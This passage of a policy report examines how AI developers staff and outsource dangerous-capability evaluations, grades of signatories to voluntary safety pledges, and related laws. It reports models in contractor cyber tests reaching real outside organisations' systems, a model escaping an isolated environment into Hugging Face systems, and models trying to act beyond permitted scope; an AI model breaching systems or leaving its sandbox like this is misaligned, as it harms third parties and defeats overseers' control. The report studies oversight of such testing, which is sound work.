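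Government institutes also have an advantage where the important facts are secret. A company's staff can't reliably tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, and shouldn't be able to look it up. METR's template allows for "proxy evaluations for classified materials", tests that stand in for material the evaluators can't use. But people without security clearance may learn only that a model failed. Engineers who don't know which answers were dangerous will find it hard to block them without also blocking harmless chemistry or physics, so a company benefits from having at least one employee with clearance.

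Independence is a weaker argument for contractors than for institutes, because a contractor that delivers bad news may lose the client. An employee has even more to lose, though, since the developer pays their whole salary. Ziosi and colleagues list several proposals for making outside evaluators more independent: pooled or public funding, assigning evaluators in turn from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Nobody has settled who would enforce these rules, and until someone does, a company that wants a flattering result can look for an evaluator who will give it one.

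Short and shallow access is a more practical problem. A team with only a few weeks to test an unfamiliar model may spend much of that time learning how to get good work out of it. Research cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggests that evaluators miss risks if they can see only a model's outputs. They may also need to examine its training data or inner workings, which developers are reluctant to expose. One proposed solution is a secure computing environment where evaluators can examine a model but can't copy it. This would help if the developer has people to set it up and answer questions.

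Developers want to keep their designs confidential, and evaluators want the same for their questions. Contracts and encrypted tests can protect both, but they make it harder for the public to check the work. Publishing the scores and keeping the tasks private, as CAISI did with PortBench, is a fair compromise.

The hardest objection to answer is that an outside report is of little use to a company where nobody can understand it. Contractors can explain their findings and recommend fixes, and ordinary engineers can make some of them. But someone at the company has to choose the evaluator, provide the right version of the model, notice if the test was poor, and argue for a delay if the results are bad. Two or three capable people could handle this for a good deal of outside work.

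### The tests that reached real companies

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, has AI models try to break into simulated computer networks so that developers can see how dangerous a model would be in a cyberattack. Investors valued it at $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In some of its tests, a mistake in the setup left the models connected to the internet. Their instructions described a simulated, isolated environment, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise, as Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reported. The developers disclosed the results one at a time:

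- On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.
- On 4 August, OpenAI reported that a model had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target.
- On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's online service.
- On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had reached the systems of three companies in May.

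According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular regards all of these as a single issue and told the four developers about it in late July. It stressed that the Meta case involved no escape from a sealed environment and no sophisticated attack.

Google says that Gemini stopped on its own in all three cases, though reports differ on how far it had got. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had stopped. It confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It was better that Gemini stopped, but the three companies hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

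These incidents suggest that the developers weren't watching their contractor closely enough. Meta learned of its breach from Irregular. Google told reporters that it detected its own breach in July, according to The Brussels Times (*Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*), but Qazinform reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month. Even by Google's account, it detected the breach at least a month after the tests.

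Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A person spending one minute on each run would need 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so a review on that scale needs software and people who know what to look for. If each breach happened in a single run, a random spot check of 1% of the runs would have had only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been running dangerous capability evaluations for longer than any late adopter, so having an in-house team doesn't guarantee good supervision. Somebody on the team has to be responsible for supervising the outside evaluator. Before a test, that person could try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and check that no fictional target shares its name with a real organisation. During the test, they could watch the network traffic, with the authority to stop a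 run. The contract could also require the evaluator to report a breach within a day. METR's template would have the developer take an outside evaluator's word that it has enough staff, but after these incidents, the developer shouldn't take the evaluator's word about its network.

Tests that developers and governments run themselves can go wrong too. In a separate OpenAI evaluation, models exploited a previously unknown weakness to leave an isolated environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ComplexDiscovery also describes tests at the UK institute in which models tried to act outside the permitted scope, though the attempts failed and no model escaped. The Irregular case is different because one contractor's mistake affected four developers at once. If each had used a different evaluator, fewer would probably have had the problem.

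Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's corrective measures and its plans for a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. Critics told The Record that the post gave no dates, didn't name the people responsible for the changes, and offered no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. Irregular said it had "no active issues today" while its audit was still under way. A client with its own security staff could ask to inspect the changes, but a client without such staff would have to rely on Irregular's account.

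### The audits promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after Google's disclosure, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, with Meta, Nvidia and xAI as late adopters. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord.

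The accord has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
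4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the response.

The external auditor here checks the company's controls rather than testing what a model can do. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its biology test before every launch and sends the result to the right executive, without finding out whether the test would detect a dangerous model. In accepting this second layer, the signatories have also accepted, at least on paper, that outsiders should work alongside an internal team.

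The accord isn't legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it doesn't specify auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, or require companies to publish the results. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objected to the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

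Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or leave the main risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the problem she describes is real. She also warns that expensive audits would shut out smaller developers. A start-up such as Magic could end up spending on an auditor what it might have spent on its first evaluator.

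The companies agreed on a timetable when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will implement their controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

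The deadlines make the promise easier to check, since a company either has an auditor by the end of the year or it doesn't. However, the auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and a company that already knows its auditor's approach may be tempted to write standards it can easily meet. The promise of an internal team may matter more than the audit for xAI, which had few safety staff in 2025. The companies could meet both December deadlines without disclosing the team's size, the audit's scope or the findings of either.

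Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027. That is a day after the companies' standards are due, and probably too early for the report to include any audit results.

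## How signatories score, and whether the Seoul pledge explains the scores

Companies have until the end of 2026 to hire the auditors they promised at the White House. For now, comparisons of the signatories rely on outside graders, who work mostly from public documents. The graders broadly agree that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ahead of the late adopters. Their grades are weaker evidence of whether a company employs people who can carry out its framework, or whether the Seoul pledge made any difference.

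### What the graders looked at

Tyler Johnston's group, the Midas Project, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, days after the deadline. The group graded companies' written commitments and, where it had evidence, how the companies had carried them out. According to the press release reprinted by the Journal of Cyber Policy, most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The failures ranged from Mistral's missing framework to Meta's finished one, which the group thought fell short.

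In December 2025, METR checked each framework for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, full elicitation and conditions for halting development. METR doesn't grade the frameworks, but adding up its results for each company gives a rough score for completeness.

| Elements present, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
| 8 | Amazon |
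| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, Nvidia |
| 4 | Cohere |

Three late adopters had written frameworks that matched those of the early adopters. One was Microsoft, which six months later released MAI-Thinking-1 without a dangerous capability evaluation. Amazon's framework lacked a condition for halting development, yet Amazon published evaluations of two models. A framework's completeness is evidently a poor guide to how much a company tests.

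In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the publicly disclosed behaviour of 16 companies with eight commitments made to the White House in 2023, the year before Seoul. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, whereas 11 of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison include a promise to protect them. The two groups of companies aren't the same, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private, but they still seem to find it much easier to promise protection than to show that they provide it.

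SaferAI, the non-profit that helped G42 with its framework, rates published frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It assesses how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. To do well on analysis, for example, a company must express the risk it will tolerate as measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence in one part of its AI Safety Index, but its own reviewers assign the scores. Because the two assessments share evidence, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

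The index is the broadest of these assessments. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. They drew on public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

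The table shows the Future of Life Institute's grades in the two most relevant domains. "Safety Frameworks" covers the published documents, and "Risk Assessment" covers the tests a company ran on its flagship model. The table also gives the overall results and each company's position on the two voluntary texts.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
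|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | B- | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | C+ | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | C | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | C- | D+ | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | Signed | No public position | D- | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public position | D- | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
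| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | D | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | F | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | F | F | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The overall score is a poor measure of evaluation capacity because it also covers matters such as user privacy, military contracts and whistleblowing. xAI, for instance, got an F for current harms after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. That grade lowered its average but has little to do with xAI's ability to test whether a model can help with weapons.

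### Whether a grade can detect a team

Risk Assessment comes closest to measuring evaluation capacity, since reviewers are supposed to judge a company's tests rather than its promises. In practice they rely on what has been published about those tests, so a company with ten excellent evaluators and no published results would probably fail. Even the elicitation indicator measures how openly a company describes its methods. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

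Meta and xAI score one step lower for testing than for frameworks, but so does Anthropic, whose testing the reviewers praised. The drop would probably be much larger if the late adopters had mostly written documents they couldn't carry out. It may be small partly because the framework grades don't depend only on the text. Reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba slightly higher marks for frameworks because both have dedicated safety teams, although neither has a framework.

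The institute's survey also asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers in each. Only Zhipu gave a figure, "10+". OpenAI listed several subteams and projects, including one for dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic listed teams such as its frontier red team, and Meta named the two groups that sign its reports.

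Zhipu's ten or more people work in what it calls its Safety Center. The company describes their job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. Its description doesn't mention dangerous capability evaluations, so the headcount doesn't show that Zhipu has an in-house evaluation team.

Zhipu also told the institute that the released version of its GLM-5 model was the one that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. The index's evidence sheet contains no details of those evaluations. Zhipu's technical report gives a score of 43.2% on the cyber test CyberGym, but not as part of a risk assessment. The company could at least have compared that score with a threshold.

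Zhipu got an F for Risk Assessment with at least ten safety staff, while xAI got a D- for a model it released in November 2025, when it probably had two or three people on its AI safety team. The difference makes sense because xAI had published benchmark results and Zhipu had published almost nothing, but it means the grades are a poor guide to headcount. The reviewers used xAI's Grok 4.1 card even though the fuller Grok 4.20 card had come out in April, so the grade may slightly understate what the company was doing by June. xAI also left the survey unanswered for the first time since the index began, which didn't help its grade.

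Companies' accounts of their own progress are no more reliable as a measure, partly because a company that promises less can fully implement its framework sooner. Meta told the institute that it had "substantially implemented" its framework, while OpenAI, which has a higher grade in both domains, said its implementation was still in progress. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, but the institute lists it as in progress elsewhere in the index.

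The index covers only four of the 17 late adopters and leaves out Amazon. That omission matters because the reviewers complained that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model they assessed, and Nemesys's weapons study for Amazon was larger than any human study the other late adopters have described.

A better test would be for an outsider to check whether the company did what its framework requires. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI governance institute, describes its research on how third parties could conduct such reviews. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. A reviewer who can interview evaluators and read internal test records could tell whether a company has staff carrying out its framework or only a well-written document, which is usually impossible to tell from the framework and model card alone.

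### Before and after Seoul

The index doesn't permit a proper before-and-after comparison because its first edition came out in late 2024, after the summit. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's report that Anthropic got a C in that edition and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which got an F.

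Meta has since improved to a D and then a D+. But the leaders improved too, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that the top performers were widening their lead in the winter edition, ten months after the deadline for frameworks. If the pledge had quickly brought the late adopters up to the leaders' level, the gap should have narrowed. However, the institute has changed its indicators and panel, so a one-step change in grade may not mean much.

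The dates of the frameworks are better evidence that the pledge had an effect. Several companies published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all cited Seoul. Some may have been preparing for European rules that would apply from August 2025, but that wouldn't explain why so many published in the same few weeks in February.

The pledge explains the timing of testing less well than the timing of the frameworks. Amazon is the strongest evidence that the pledge led to testing, since it published thresholds in February 2025 and reported a test of Nova Premier against them later that year. Meta published its first full report on dangerous capabilities 14 months after its framework, and xAI's safety team stayed tiny for most of 2025. The pledge seems to have worked for publishing frameworks, which had a deadline, but the companies set no deadline in Seoul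 for hiring evaluators or running a first test.

Hiring dates would be much more informative than another round of grades, but none of the late adopters has published them.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers concluded that over the same period Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause. Some of the new conditions for pausing depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a revision isn't automatically a breach. But if the pledge couldn't keep the three companies with the most experienced evaluators to their original promises, it probably did little to constrain the others.

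### Companies that never signed

As a rough comparison, the four graded late adopters average 0.80 overall, and the index's two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. The three early adopters average 2.32. Signing is therefore associated with a difference of about 0.13 grade points, compared with about 1.5 for having a framework before Seoul.

Even the small difference depends on Meta. The other three late adopters average 0.62, slightly below the non-signatories. In Risk Assessment, Meta and xAI did better than Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Zhipu and Mistral got an F, the same as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

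Zhipu and Alibaba are the most useful pair to compare. Both are Chinese developers of capable models that anyone can download, and neither has published a framework. Zhipu signed in Seoul and Alibaba didn't, yet they scored 0.88 and 0.87 overall. They got identical grades in five of the six domains, and Alibaba did better in the sixth, governance. These grades show no sign that the pledge changed how Zhipu tests its models.

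Both companies also work under the same national rules. The Future of Life Institute found no binding Chinese regulation that specifically covers severe risks from the most advanced models or specifies how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai lists self-replication and help with biological weapons among the possible dangers, but its main testing requirement concerns cyberattacks. National guidance recommends regular safety testing. Chinese companies may be more inclined to satisfy regulators than to publish voluntary promises, so both could be doing more than outsiders can see.

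All twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list of those with safety frameworks had signed the Seoul pledge, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hadn't signed, had no framework. This suggests the pledge worked, but companies chose whether to sign. Signing was easy for a company that already planned to write a framework and unattractive to one that didn't want to, so willingness to write a framework could explain both the signatures and the frameworks.

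The grading also slightly favours signatories. Signing the Seoul commitments is one of the 37 indicators, and reviewers gave some companies without frameworks a little credit for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed these signatures as generic. With only two non-signatories, both from the same country, a few generous or harsh marks could reverse the result.

### Laws that asked for more

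The Seoul promises now overlap with legal duties, some of which are more specific.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Binding on large developers of frontier models | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Framework | Publish one | Write, implement, comply with and publish one | Adopt a state-of-the-art one |
| Thresholds | Set limits for intolerable risk | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Define measurable risk tiers, including one the model hasn't reached |
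| Tests | Assess risks before deployment | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results by the time a new model is deployed | Run evaluations that are at least state of the art |
| Outside evaluators | Explain how, if at all, they take part | Report the extent of their involvement | Provide for independent outside evaluation in some cases |

SB 53 turns an important part of the pledge into a duty, but it doesn't require companies to report the number or qualifications of their evaluators. The European code goes further on staff, judging by METR's template, which is based mainly on the code. The code gives companies a clearer reason to hire evaluators than either the pledge or SB 53 does.

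xAI's frameworks show the effect of law on documents unusually clearly. In the version dated 30 December 2025, just before SB 53 began to apply, xAI declared that the framework complied with the law. It also copied the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Six months later, xAI took its terminology and its four main risks from the European code, and acknowledged this in footnotes. xAI's list of evaluation methods, from question sets and red-teaming to human uplift studies and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", matches the code's list word for word. xAI writes that its evaluations "may include" these methods, so it hasn't committed to using any particular one.

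The code also calls for measurable risk tiers, which xAI's published framework lacks. The borrowed wording is good evidence that the law prompted the revision, but it doesn't show that xAI hired anyone to run the listed tests. xAI had already reported better testing in its April model card, before the new framework took effect.

Other companies' records make it hard to credit the code alone. Meta published the most detailed evaluations of any late adopter, although it declined to sign the code. Mistral signed and came last in the index, though it may describe some of its work only to regulators. The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the code.

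SB 53 also can't explain why Meta reports its dangerous capability evaluations in far more detail than xAI does. Both are large American developers subject to the law, and both signed the Seoul commitments.

Legal thresholds may even have reduced testing at Microsoft. The company had tied its framework to them before it released MAI-Thinking-1, which probably fell below them. The Seoul pledge had no computing threshold, but its definition of frontier AI could have given Microsoft a similar excuse to test less.

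The pledge may deserve some indirect credit for testing that companies now do because of SB 53. The law requires companies to publish the same kind of document that the signatories had promised in Seoul. Twelve companies had already published one by the time Newsom signed the law, which probably made the requirement easier to write and harder for the industry to call impractical.

### Incidents, acquisitions and stronger models

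After a public scandal, companies tend to hire people to work on the harm that was in the news. After Grok's sexualised images, xAI advertised for staff to work on abuse and child safety. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, Meta has faced a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, which gives it a strong reason to hire specialists in that field. Neither case gives the company much reason to hire virologists. The security failures of July to September 2026 are more relevant, and within weeks of the last disclosure six companies had promised internal teams to check their controls. But Meta had published its first full evaluation in April, and Amazon had tested Nova Premier the year before, so those failures can't have caused either evaluation.

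Acquisitions explain more at Meta, which gained evaluators through its Scale AI deal and rebuilt its AI organisation after Llama 4 failed. Neither event was obviously connected to the Seoul pledge. The pledge may still have influenced what the new staff worked on, since Meta already had a framework that called for evaluations of weapons and cyberattack risks.

More capable models also gave companies a reason to test. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In June, citing national security, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, within days of its release. After that, any company with a comparable model had a commercial interest in learning what that model could do before the government did.

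But greater capability doesn't by itself lead to published testing. Zhipu was only months behind the leaders but published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Within about a year, Meta had a stronger model, new evaluators, a new law to comply with and an earlier promise to keep. Its public record doesn't show which of these led it to pay for the tests.
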